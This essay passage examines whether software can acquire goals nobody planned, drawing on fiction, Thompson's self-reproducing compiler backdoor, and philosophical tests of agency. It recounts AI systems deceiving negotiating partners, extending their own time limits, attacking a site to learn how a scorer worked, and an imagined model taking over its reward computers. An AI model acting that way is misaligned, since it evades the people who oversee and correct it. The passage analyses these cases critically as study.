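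The robot in *Short Circuit* can already see, move and aim, so a fault might plausibly change its targets. But a fault such as a reversed sign would only reverse an existing goal, not give the robot the sense of humour and fear of death it acquires in the film.

### Programs that take a task too far

In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student writes a program to break into other computers and stay hidden. The program spreads across the network and contacts him years later. By then it is intelligent and determined to survive. In William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (2011), a program rewords emails so that the sender is more likely to get what they ask for. Its lead developer fears that the company will cancel the project and secretly tells the program to promote it. The program starts altering and sending emails by itself, and it obtains more servers and protection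 for the project.

These plots are closer to documented events. The AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit, pricing agents set out to avoid price wars, and agents given impossible tasks attacked Hugging Face while trying to learn how a scorer worked. In each case, people gave a task to a system capable of pursuing it, and the system found a means they had not intended. The plot of *Avogadro Corp* requires no further accident, because an optimiser for persuasive emails that is told to keep a project alive can do so by persuading the managers who could end it.

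The program in *The Adolescence of P-1* has to improve over several years without losing its original aim, whereas the agents in the documented cases pursued their unplanned means within particular tasks or training runs. A program that spreads and hides will tend to last, and an observer could describe that as a drive to survive. But a worm that copies itself exactly cannot become more intelligent, and Lenski and colleagues noted that real computer viruses need people to change them.

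### A model that plays a part

*It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, resembles the parable of the Predict-O-Matic in that it builds its plot from existing training methods. A researcher starts an evolutionary search that tries out random programs in simulated games and keeps those that earn the most reward. One of them, HQU, improves suddenly and comes to represent itself as an agent in a world. It then takes on a role in five steps:

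1. HQU reads a web page about "Clippy", an AI that behaves well at first and later turns on people to make paperclips.
2. HQU's own history looks like Clippy's, so the idea "I am Clippy" slightly improves its predictions, and training preserves the idea.
3. HQU imagines Clippy seizing the computers that set its reward, and predicts an enormous reward.
4. HQU gives the idea a probability of only 0.001%, but the imagined reward is large enough to shift its choices towards what Clippy would do.
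5. HQU treats those choices as further evidence that it is Clippy.

The fourth step is ordinary arithmetic. If seizing the computers would earn a billion points and playing normally earns 100, a 0.001% chance of the billion is worth 10,000 points on average. In the fifth step, the process reinforces itself. In the story, the probability reaches 0.1% and then rises by one unit of log odds an hour. If the logarithm is natural, the odds multiply by about 2.7 each hour, and after seven hours HQU would put the probability that it is Clippy at about 50%.

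That last loop depends on a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability,

new odds = old odds × P(action | Clippy) / P(action | not Clippy).

HQU acts like Clippy because the imagined reward is so large, and it would do so whether or not it was Clippy. The two probabilities on the right are therefore about equal, and the odds should barely change. Gwern calls the idea delusional, so the mistake may be deliberate. Real models are, however, influenced by records of their own behavior. In Menon and colleagues' investment simulation, several models kept pursuing an old goal after reading how they or another model had pursued it.

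Other parts of the mechanism have support too. Vetter and colleagues studied features that make models misbehave and traced them to web stories about villains and harmful agents. But training on such stories was not enough by itself, because the models in that line of research started to misbehave only after further training on bad examples or when researchers strengthened those features directly.

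The third step seems weaker. HQU uses its experience with simulated games to estimate the reward for taking over the world, and an estimate so far outside that experience could easily be wrong. The step also works only if HQU values the reward itself, and training may not produce that. The CoinRun program, for example, was rewarded for getting coins but learned to run right.

Luck also plays a part in this story. Gwern suggests several possible causes for HQU's sudden improvement, including a faulty processor that gives it too many resources. Unlike the champagne in *Electric Dreams*, this fault occurs during a search that keeps whatever scores well.

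### *Coding Machines*

Lawrence Kesteloot's short story *Coding Machines* (2009) is about a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Three programmers, Dave, Patrick and the narrator, look for the cause of a crash and find instructions in Dave's compiled program that his source code does not call for.

One of these instructions subtracts a number from itself, which would normally give zero, but it also subtracts the carry bit, a flag left by the previous calculation, so the result is either 0 or −1. Patrick and the narrator spend an afternoon working out that four of the strange instructions together test whether a number is positive, negative or zero, which a programmer would have done with a simple comparison.

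The compiler's source code contains no sign of what they found, but its compiled version has large sections of similar code. The narrator recompiles it from the official source, but nothing changes. Dave realizes that the infected compiler did the recompiling, so it could infect its replacement. A search of the computer then turns up a three-page list of infected programs, including the web browser and the software that runs Java and Python.

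The three find nothing wrong with the assembler, a simpler program that translates instructions written by hand. They spend two weeks writing a crude compiler in assembly language and use it to build a clean copy of the original. They also discover that the infection sends messages over the network. Their monitoring software and a modern network switch hide the messages, but an oscilloscope and an old switch reveal them.

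Then a letter arrives from another group of programmers, who know of three earlier cases and count the narrator's office as the fourth:

1. In Virginia, the worm changed finished programs. Recompiling cleaned them, but only for a few hours.
2. In San Diego, it changed the source code as well.
3. In Spain, it changed the source code of the compiler.
4. In the narrator's office, it changed only the compiled compiler, which infects itself again whenever someone rebuilds it.

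According to the letter, machines are doing this by trial and error. They generate random instructions until some work, and they release the worm in the same way. Each version disrupts one team until that team finds a weakness in it, and the next version corrects that weakness.

Patrick's more modest explanation is that the code may have no purpose, since viruses "spread because they're good at spreading." This is also true of the five-character replicator from the random soup.

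The narrator admits that "we had no evidence at all" that machines were responsible, "only the lack of another explanation." He considers whether human virus writers might have used a program to generate the instructions at random, but rejects the idea because he is sure no human would write a worm this way.

He gives up that possibility too easily. In 1987 the computer scientist Massalin described a superoptimizer, a program that tries sequences of instructions until it finds the shortest one that gives the right results. Its best-known discovery finds the sign of a number in four instructions, one of which subtracts a number from itself with carry. Kesteloot's example looks very much as if it was borrowed from this one. A person with such a tool could have produced the strange code, so the code is evidence of a search but little evidence of who began it.

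### The compiler that kept a secret

The self-infecting compiler is real. Ken Thompson described it in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his Turing Award lecture.

Programmers often write a compiler in the language that it translates, so each version translates the next. Thompson's harmless example is a new symbol for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler cannot translate the symbol, so a programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source code and compiles it once. The resulting compiler can translate the symbol. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with the symbol, and every later compiler will still translate it correctly, although the number no longer appears in the source. Thompson thought this was as close to a "learning" program as anything he had seen.

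Thompson used the same principle to hide a change. The altered compiler recognised the Unix login program and made it accept an extra password. It also recognised its own source code and put both alterations back into the new version. Once he had compiled the altered compiler, he could delete the alterations from the source, and anyone who used it to rebuild the compiler from that clean source would get them again. He warned that the same could be done in lower levels of a machine, where it would be even harder to detect. The letter in *Coding Machines* likewise predicts that the worm will move down into the assembler, the disk or the processor.

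Thompson designed every part of this deliberately. According to a programmer's notes titled *Trusting Trust*, he later confirmed that he had carried out the attack inside his organisation. The hidden code had a bug in how it handled a piece of text, which made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. A colleague noticed the growth and recompiled the compiler from assembly language to investigate, which removed the hidden code. The programmers in the story choose much the same fix.

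Each compiler passed that unplanned extra byte on to the next, as organisms pass on mutations. The byte was harmful to the hidden code because it led to the code's removal.

Other people have since carried out real attacks on compilers. jpluimers (2016), in *Ken Thompson*, mentions a 2009 virus in Delphi, a system for writing Windows programs. The virus, Induc, altered a standard library so that newly compiled programs carried copies of it, and those programs could infect other Delphi installations. The first version did nothing except spread, much as Patrick suggests, although a person had written it.

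### What the worm would still need

Thompson's compiler passes on one fixed change, but the worm in *Coding Machines* has to improve. That requires variation between copies, a test that some copies pass and others fail, and a record of what worked.

Patrick proposes a sensible source of variation. Some human-written viruses alter their own code while keeping the same behaviour, which helps them escape virus scanners. Such a virus copies itself, and scanners would remove the versions they recognised, so selection could make it better at hiding. To gain a new function, it would also need copying errors that happened to be useful, because its deliberate alterations preserve its behaviour.

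Trial and error can easily find a sequence as short as the story's four instructions, but longer code has to build on shorter code that is already useful, as it did in Avida. Code that recognises a compiler but inserts the wrong instructions harms a worm, because it breaks the compiler and draws attention.

Selection accumulates changes only through the variants that survive, so if it had produced the worm, programmers should have seen many variants at once, most of them defective, with crashes in thousands of offices. The letter instead describes one version spread throughout the world, a single affected team, and then a new version that corrects the weakness this team found. For that to happen, something would have to observe how the team removed the worm, work out a correction and send it everywhere.

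This is a planned experiment, even if the planner is bad at predicting people. Whatever ran it would represent an outcome and choose actions to reach it, so it would already have a goal in the strong sense. The hidden network traffic could carry its reports and corrections. Patrick's purposeless virus is plausible, but the letter replaces it with a planner, and nothing in the story explains how that planner came to exist.

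### Facebook's chatbots

Newspapers told a similar story as fact in the summer of 2017. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, collected headlines about Facebook shutting down an AI that had invented its own language, including one that asked whether humans had created Frankenstein. According to the subheading of Thubron's *Facebook shuts down AI system after it invents own language*, the system "decided English was too slow and inefficient".

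In the experiment, reported in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two programs had to divide some books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Each program had its own values for the items and could not see the other's. The whole collection was worth 10 points to each program, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people and then practised with reinforcement learning. When the researchers updated both programs during practice, their messages drifted away from English. One message mostly repeated the words "to me". The reward depended only on the deal, so departing from English did not reduce it as long as the programs still understood each other. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared the result to shorthand, in which repeating a word five times might mean five copies of an item.

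Lewis and colleagues wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they kept one program fixed and trained another against it. After every four updates for reward, they made one for imitating human messages. Mike Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and the project had not been shut down, though the team had stopped the experiments in which the programs misused English. Batra complained that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as "shutting down AI", according to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017).

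Most of the alarmed reports focused on the language and overlooked a more interesting result. Some programs pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so they could later concede it. Lewis and colleagues write that the programs learned to deceive "without any explicit human design". The researchers gave examples but didn't count how often this happened, and a program could repeat a trick that works without modeling its opponent's beliefs.

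One version of the program did look ahead. It generated 10 possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the highest expected score. Against a program that only imitated people, it averaged 7.3 points to its opponent's 5.1. Choosing messages for their predicted results fits the strong sense of a goal. People had given it the goal of getting a good deal, and it could find deception as a means to that goal.

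Lewis also told Snopes that AI systems "are always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them by people". This claim fits his experiment, but the CoinRun program later showed it was too broad.

The claim that the programs "decided" against English left out the actual cause, the reward. *Electric Dreams*, *Short Circuit* and the stories of machines that wake up through sheer size also leave out anything that would favour one change over another. *Avogadro Corp* and Gwern's story include an optimiser, and their mechanisms have the closest real counterparts, though their machines are far more capable and persistent than the documented ones. *Coding Machines* is right that code can survive a clean rebuild and that viruses need no purpose, but its letter attributes to trial and error an experiment that only a planner could have run.

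## When does unplanned change count as learning or agency?

Nobody planned for the CoinRun program to run past its coins or for an AI customer service agent to hand out refunds, but people might naturally say that each program learned something and then acted on it. The clock drift that made the Patriot battery miss was also unplanned, yet few people would call it learning. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for telling such cases apart, and these often give conflicting results.

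### Two tests of learning

Mitchell defines learning only by results, so a program learns if its score on some task improves with experience. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, the philosopher Fred Dretske instead described learning as a process in which an internal state comes to control behaviour because of what that state indicates.

Take a rat in a cage where pressing a lever produces food, but only while a light is on.

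1. Some state of the rat's brain occurs only when the light is on, so it indicates the light. At this point it has no effect on the lever.
2. The rat presses the lever while the light is on and gets food. As this happens again and again, a connection forms between the brain state and pressing.
3. The state now causes pressing because it indicates the light. Dretske says that it has acquired the job of indicating the light and therefore represents it. Having a job, it can also fail at it, so the rat can now be wrong about the light.

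Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. The light coming on is a triggering cause, because it sets off the press. What the brain state indicates is a structuring cause, because it explains why the light leads to a press rather than, say, grooming.

A browser's cache passes Mitchell's test if the task is loading pages and the measure is speed, because the browser gets faster with experience. It fails Dretske's test, which requires a state to gain control over behaviour because of what it indicates. Programmers gave stored copies that control before the user had visited any pages, by writing the rule "if there is a stored copy, show it".

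Software can also learn something that makes it worse at its job. In the simulation by Shao and colleagues, the agent's record of ratings came to guide its actions because it indicated what customers would rate highly, but the agent got worse at its job, judged by the shop's interests.

Dretske's account doesn't require anyone to plan the change. Suppose a memory fault turns on one switch in the imaginary twenty-switch filter, connecting a detector for the word "click" to the verdict. If nobody tests the filter, what "click" indicates plays no part in why the connection exists, even if the connection happens to help. If the change survives a test because the filter now catches more spam, the connection lasts because "click" indicates spam, and the filter has learned something.

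This example also shows a weakness in Dretske's test. The two filters could be identical in every bit and treat the next message the same way, but by that test only one would have learned. The test helps explain how a program reached its current state, but it doesn't help predict what the program will do.

His definition of indication is also strict. A state indicates something only if, given certain fixed background conditions, the state guarantees it. In Graham's filter, an email containing the word "cash" had a 97.1% probability of being spam, which isn't enough. Most of what programs learn is statistical, so the test can apply to them only if it allows some exceptions.

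### Purpose as correction

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) contains the oldest well-known test of machine purpose. It classifies objects by their visible behaviour, regardless of what they are made of.

They first divide behaviour into active and passive. An object is active if it supplies the energy for what it does. The marble in a bowl has a goal in the weak sense, but it is passive because its energy comes from whoever pushed it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition, as with a torpedo that seeks its target. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful, even though someone built the clock for a purpose, because its hands don't move towards a final position.

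Negative feedback makes the difference in the torpedo, which uses signals from the target to measure and reduce its error in course. Positive feedback adds to the input instead of correcting it. Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that all purposeful behaviour needs negative feedback at some stage, though the signals may stop before the movement does, as when a snake strikes too fast to correct itself on the way. They also rank purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba moves towards the source it is reacting to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be.

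The test is easy to pass, since even a thermostat does, and it lets the observer choose the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but thought the concept too useful to give up.

It also excludes some behaviour that is clearly purposeful. A person may spend an hour looking for a ring that fell down a drain last week. No signal from the ring corrects the search, but the search still has a purpose. Explaining it requires mentioning something inside the person, such as a belief about where the ring might be, which the 1943 method deliberately leaves out.

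### Goals as a useful description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed, roughly, that a system has goals if an observer can predict its behavior better by treating it "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires than by applying physics. He called these two approaches the intentional stance and the physical stance.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates whether a system's behavior is better explained by a goal or by a mechanism. A falling stone could be described as wanting to reach the ground, but that would not explain why its path is a parabola, so physics explains it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. A goal better describes the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo. Without search, the network only reacts to positions, but a mechanical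 description of it is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot of its behavior.

Orseau and colleagues compare a device explanation of a system's behaviour with an agent explanation, as Langosco and colleagues later did for game-playing programs. The device follows a table of reactions, and the agent usually takes the best step towards some goal. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

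P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

The paper tests this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described either as a device that reacts only to its last move and what is in front of it, or as an agent heading for one of the balloons. The paper's probabilities imply the following odds.

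| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device. The rule "turn right at a wall" explains its path better than a goal of avoiding walls does.

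The result can depend on whether the observer allows agents to change their goals. In one run, the triangle set out towards one balloon and then went to another. The agent explanation won easily if agents could change goals, but the device explanation won if an agent had to keep one goal.

Two objections suggest that behaviour that looks purposeful is not enough to establish agency. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, imagine a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Because the rock is ideal for stopping the water, a method that considers only actual behaviour may count it as an agent. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* describes a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly, seemingly because it wants the fly. The essay argues that if one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement in every case, thoughtful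 people would conclude that it was wrong, not merely unnecessary, to say the chameleon wanted the fly.

A defender of Dennett can accept the mechanistic explanation and still find it useful to predict the system's behavior by attributing a goal to it. That reply works, but it requires giving up any claim about what is inside the system. A good score on this test therefore cannot show that a program has a goal in the strong sense.

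### What if its actions worked differently?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock does not meet this definition, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to make a profit qualifies because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

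Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30.

Experimenters can change a mouse's environment and let it discover the change through repeated trials. If they usually put the cheese on the left, a mouse that is after the cheese will start choosing left. It will also start choosing left if they keep the cheese on the right but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. A mouse that turns right only out of habit would keep turning right in both cases.

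The same method separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, changes to the ice would stop affecting its choice, which would show that position had only been a means.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Similarly, a trained game-playing program usually fails because its weights no longer change, while the training process that produced it passes. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

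The test needs experiments, or at least good guesses about their results, and it counts only changes that the system has had a chance to find out about. The result can also depend on which variables the researcher includes in the causal diagram. A diagram of the mouse might include only its choice, its position and the cheese, or it might also include a variable for the rule behind each of these, such as how slippery the ice is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent only in the second kind of diagram, although the two are essentially the same model. It also objects to the yes-or-no answer and proposes measuring the degree of goal-directedness instead.

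### A system that draws its own boundary

The most demanding test comes from research on living things. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires an agent to define itself as an individual, be an active source of its interactions with its surroundings, and regulate that activity according to norms. The paper combines these conditions by describing an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. Even very simple precursors of cells can meet these conditions.

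The first condition rules out most machines. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a robot is an individual in much the same way, because a designer or observer decides what belongs to it and what counts as working well. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Something must therefore be able to distinguish itself from its surroundings, and they think living things do.

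The source of energy is also a poor guide to who is acting. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed a bird's soaring flight as passive because the wind supplies the energy. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that a gliding bird steers with very small movements, and it seems odd to deny that gliding is something the bird does.

The definition does not require life, but it excludes nearly all present software. A chess program considers moves, predicts replies and picks the move most likely to win, but it does not meet the definition because winning does nothing to keep the program in existence. Someone asking whether things can go well or badly for a system has a reason to require that it have norms of its own. But lacking such norms is not grounds for dismissing the chess program if the question is whether software will work towards an outcome that nobody chose.

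### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from a version of that definition and argue that a system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference. A frame consists of four choices:

- **A boundary.** A person using a stick may or may not include the stick. In a learning program, the boundary might enclose the whole network or only its last few layers.
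- **A set of causes.** Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model.
- **A standard for goals.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having exactly that goal, and a rock can count as having the goal of rolling downhill. An observer needs some further principle to say which goals are meaningful.
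- **A standard for adapting.** A program that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if any change in its output counts, and never adapts if only a change in its rule counts.

Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical, and they say that a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof are still to come. Many disputes about agency turn out to be about which system is under discussion. For example, whether a thermostat would adapt to a cooler depends on whether its designers count as part of the system. Both answers are correct, but Abel and colleagues go further than their examples support when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. A person who wants to know what the thermostat will do tonight has a good reason to leave the designers out.

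### Numbers that sort themselves

A much-discussed claim about unplanned goals concerns some of the simplest programs there are. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, took three standard methods for putting numbers in order. Normally one program compares the numbers and moves them. In this study each of 100 numbers ran a rule of its own, in parallel with the others:

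- Under the bubble rule, a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller and with its right neighbour if it is bigger.
- Under the insertion rule, a number can see everything to its left. If that part is already in order, it swaps with its left neighbour when it is the smaller of the two.
- Under the selection rule, a number aims for a particular place, at first the far left. It swaps with the number there if it is smaller, and otherwise aims one place further right.

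All three versions sorted the numbers. The researchers then "froze" some numbers, so that they did not move when their rule required it. When other numbers could still push the frozen ones aside, the bubble rule left the fewest errors, with averages of 0, 0.8 and 2.64 for one, two and three frozen numbers, compared with 2.24, 4.36 and 13.24 for the selection rule. When the frozen numbers could not move at all, the selection rule left the fewest, with averages of 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91. The self-sorting versions left fewer errors than the traditional programs in these tests.

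Zhang and colleagues also report "delayed gratification", by which they mean moving away from a goal for a while in order to gain later. They define sortedness as the share of numbers that are bigger than the number to their left. If sortedness falls and then rises, delayed gratification is

(rise − fall) / fall.

The average grew from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three for the bubble rule, and from 1.1 to 1.19 for the insertion rule. The selection rule showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the first two rules backtrack more when there are obstacles, and therefore do not just wander at random.

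But a score can fall without any choice to wait. Suppose the bubble rule has to sort 2, 4, 1 and 3. Sortedness automatically counts the first number as correct.

| Numbers | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

At the start, 4 and 1 are the only neighbours in the wrong order, so the rule permits only one swap and no better move is passed up. That swap lowers sortedness by 25 points, and the next two raise it by 50, which gives a delayed gratification of 1. The last column counts every pair in the wrong order, whether or not the two are neighbours. By that measure, the list never gets further from sorted order, because swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order always removes exactly one such pair. The same holds for the insertion rule.

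The traditional programs also show delayed gratification, so it doesn't come from giving each number its own rule. A higher average doesn't necessarily mean more backtracking, because the formula measures the size of each recovery relative to the fall before it, not the number of falls.

The other surprise was that when half the numbers followed one rule and half another, numbers with the same rule gathered together partway through the sort. None of the rules refers to which rule a number follows. The share of neighbours with the same rule began at 50%, as expected by chance. It peaked at 72% for bubble and selection, 69% for selection and insertion, and 65% for bubble and insertion, then fell back to 50%.

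The size of this effect is uncertain. As a control, the researchers gave the numbers two labels but the same rule. The paper's text reports control peaks of 57% to 65%, which would leave an effect of only 4 to 12 percentage points. However, a figure caption lists the controls as not significantly different from 50%.

Differences in speed may explain the clustering. The selection rule needs about 1,100 swaps to sort the numbers, and the other two need about 2,450 and 2,480. Numbers following a faster rule would reach their part of the row first and sit together until the slower ones arrived. Bubble and insertion are almost equally fast, and they clustered least. Zhang and colleagues accept this possibility.

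They nevertheless describe clustering as something the system seeks, and another of their experiments suggests a way to check this. They used ten copies of each number from 1 to 10, so that clusters could survive in a fully sorted row, and clusters did survive in two of the three mixtures. Suppose somebody then broke up the clusters by swapping copies of the same number that belonged to different types. The row would still be in order, so no rule would call for a swap and the clusters would never return. Sorting is a goal in the weak sense, because the numbers reach the same order from any starting arrangement, but clustering in a finished row isn't a goal even in that sense.

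A broader objection is that the researchers created the behaviour when they rewrote one program as a hundred interacting ones. This is clearly true of the clustering, since numbers can't follow different rules if a single program moves them all. The result still has value, but the familiar sorting program had no unnoticed ability to cluster.

Zhang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that "there is no magic here", and that everything the numbers do follows from the rules. They reply that such behaviour is very hard to predict from the rules, so researchers should test even simple systems for abilities rather than assume they know them all. They add that underestimating a system's agency causes problems, as overestimating it does. The advice to test is sound, and unplanned behaviour in much less artificial programs supports it. But surprising behaviour can be useful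 to study even if nothing in the system has it as a goal.

### Five cases

None of these tests depends on whether a change was planned, so an unplanned change can pass them. The table applies them to five cases of unplanned behaviour: the Amazon booksellers' pricing loop, the five-character replicator from the random soup, the tone circuit that Thompson evolved, the CoinRun player after training, and the customer service agent that stored its ratings in memory.

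| Case | Improves with experience | A state gains control because of what it indicates | Corrects itself towards a target | A goal describes it better | Adapts if its actions work differently | Own boundary and norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing loop | No | No | No | No | No; with its sellers, probably | No |
| Replicator | No | No | No | Disputed | No; the soup, perhaps | Disputed |
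| Tone circuit | No; its search, yes | Disputed | No | Disputed | No; with its search, yes | No |
| CoinRun player | No; in training, yes | Probably, in training | Disputed | Disputed | No; with its training, yes | No |
| Refund-giving agent | Depends on the measure | Probably | Disputed | Yes | Probably | No |

In several cases, whether something counts as learning or agency depends on what we include in the system. Thompson's circuit scored lower on a new part of the chip and did not adjust, but the search that produced it adapted within 100 generations. The CoinRun player cannot change its weights, but moving the coin in a few training levels made training produce a different player. Even a soup of random programs adapts in a sense, since another kind of replicator took over the Z80 soup when it had no block-copy instructions.

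Dretske's test raises the same difficulty for the circuit. Something in it registered how long the input had been high, and the search kept circuits in which this controlled the output. But no single circuit ever changed its connections, whereas in the rat the connection forms within one animal. The CoinRun network did change during training, and signs of an obstacle presumably came to control its jumps because they indicated an obstacle. To confirm this, researchers would have to find the state inside the network that indicates an obstacle and controls the jumps.

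The pricing loop is the clearest failure on the feedback test, because each price pushed the next one up. One seller's program considered alone is harder to classify, because it kept its price just below its rival's, and Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a goal as a definite relation to another object. The refund-giving agent had both kinds of feedback. A poor rating would have corrected an action by making it look less successful, but each well-rated refund strengthened the case for the next. The simple rule of running right and jumping at gaps would get the CoinRun player to the end of a level without any signal from the end.

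That simple rule, like "turn right at a wall" for the triangle, also makes the intentional stance doubtful for the CoinRun player. But the player faces far more varied scenes than the triangle, so a complete list of its reactions might be much longer than a statement of its goal. For the tone circuit, "it tells the two tones apart" is a better guide than any physical account, since nobody has fully explained how the circuit works. But it has only two outputs, and Kenton and colleagues point out that a goal can hardly shorten the description of something with so few possible behaviours. The replicator's whole copying loop is five characters long, so a goal adds nothing to a description of one copy, though it may still conveniently summarise what happens to a soup full of them.

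The replicator comes closest to having norms of its own, because its activity keeps its pattern in existence. But it doesn't set its own boundary, since the experimenters fixed the length of a program at 64 bytes and split every joined pair in the middle, and it regulates nothing. AI agents that rewrite their own core instructions, as some did on Moltbook, don't set their own boundaries either, because the people who wrote the surrounding software decided which files belong to the agent. These agents also depend on somebody paying for the computer to keep running.

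The refund-giving agent is the strongest candidate for passing the causal test without help from its makers. Its language model's weights were fixed, like the CoinRun player's, but its actions also depended on its memory, which kept changing. If customers had started giving low ratings after refunds, the recorded success rate for refunds would have fallen, and the agent would probably have granted fewer. Reversing the ratings halfway through the simulation would test this. The outcome is uncertain because some models in Menon and colleagues' investment simulation kept pursuing an old goal after their instructions changed.

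## Is there a sound argument that software cannot come by goals on its own?

Some writers have argued that a machine's goals must come from people, whatever the tests of agency suggest about its behaviour. If they are right, either the CoinRun program did not have a goal of running to the right, or that goal somehow belonged to the researchers who trained it.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

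In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints the note in which she warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Applied to goals, her remark becomes this argument:

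1. A computer does only what its instructions make it do.
2. The people who wrote the instructions knew what they were ordering.
3. Therefore a computer pursues only goals that people knowingly gave it.

The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* makes a similar point about modern computers, which people instruct to perform elementary operations on bits. At that level, the first premise is true except when hardware fails. The second premise is much weaker, because a developer who trains a neural network orders a vast number of multiplications without knowing what weights they will produce.

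Turing wrote in 1950 that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out what they would do, or had done so in a hurry. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to assume that anyone who grasps a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its outputs for new numbers from its earlier ones.

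Surprise doesn't prove that a machine has a goal, and Turing's number program had none. *Thinking And Machines*, a critic's reply to an article of April 1957, required much more than surprise. The machine had to give a response that nobody could calculate even from its full specification, and that was not due to chance or breakdown. An ordinary computer cannot do this, because the same instructions and inputs always give the same result. But a machine can have a goal without meeting this requirement. Anyone with a route planner's map and code could calculate which road it would choose, and it would still be choosing roads to reach its destination.

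Turing also observed that Lovelace had not written that the machine could do "only" what we order it to do. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing the machines of her time and had not ruled out a machine that could learn.

### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture published in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) discussed learning machines and rejected the popular belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". He also rejected the conclusion people drew from it, that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

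His main example was a program that played checkers. A simple version scores each possible move by adding up factors such as captured pieces and mobility, each with a fixed weight. Between games, a learning version works out which weights would have best separated its wins from its losses, then uses those. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape their makers' "completely effective control". He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but perhaps too late to prevent a disaster.

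Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer".

The two men were largely answering different questions. Wiener asked whether a maker can foresee and stop what a machine does, while Samuel asked where its intentions come from. Samuel's checkers program could find a strategy he had never thought of, but winning was still the goal he had given it. Likewise, Wiener's bottle factory might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, but the owner had chosen its programmed goal of maximum output.

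CoinRun is a harder case for Samuel, because "derived from" can mean either "serving" or "produced by". A good set of weights serves the aim of winning, but running past the coin does not serve the aim of collecting it. Samuel could correctly say that the goal was still derived from the programmers' rules, since their reward, levels and training method produced it. But it doesn't follow that anybody chose the goal, just as someone who deals the top card from a shuffled pack hasn't chosen that card.

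So a goal can come from people even if none of them chose it. Samuel also made an exception for "an infrequent case of malfunctioning", which would cover the imaginary robot that moves away from its charger after a fault reverses a sign.

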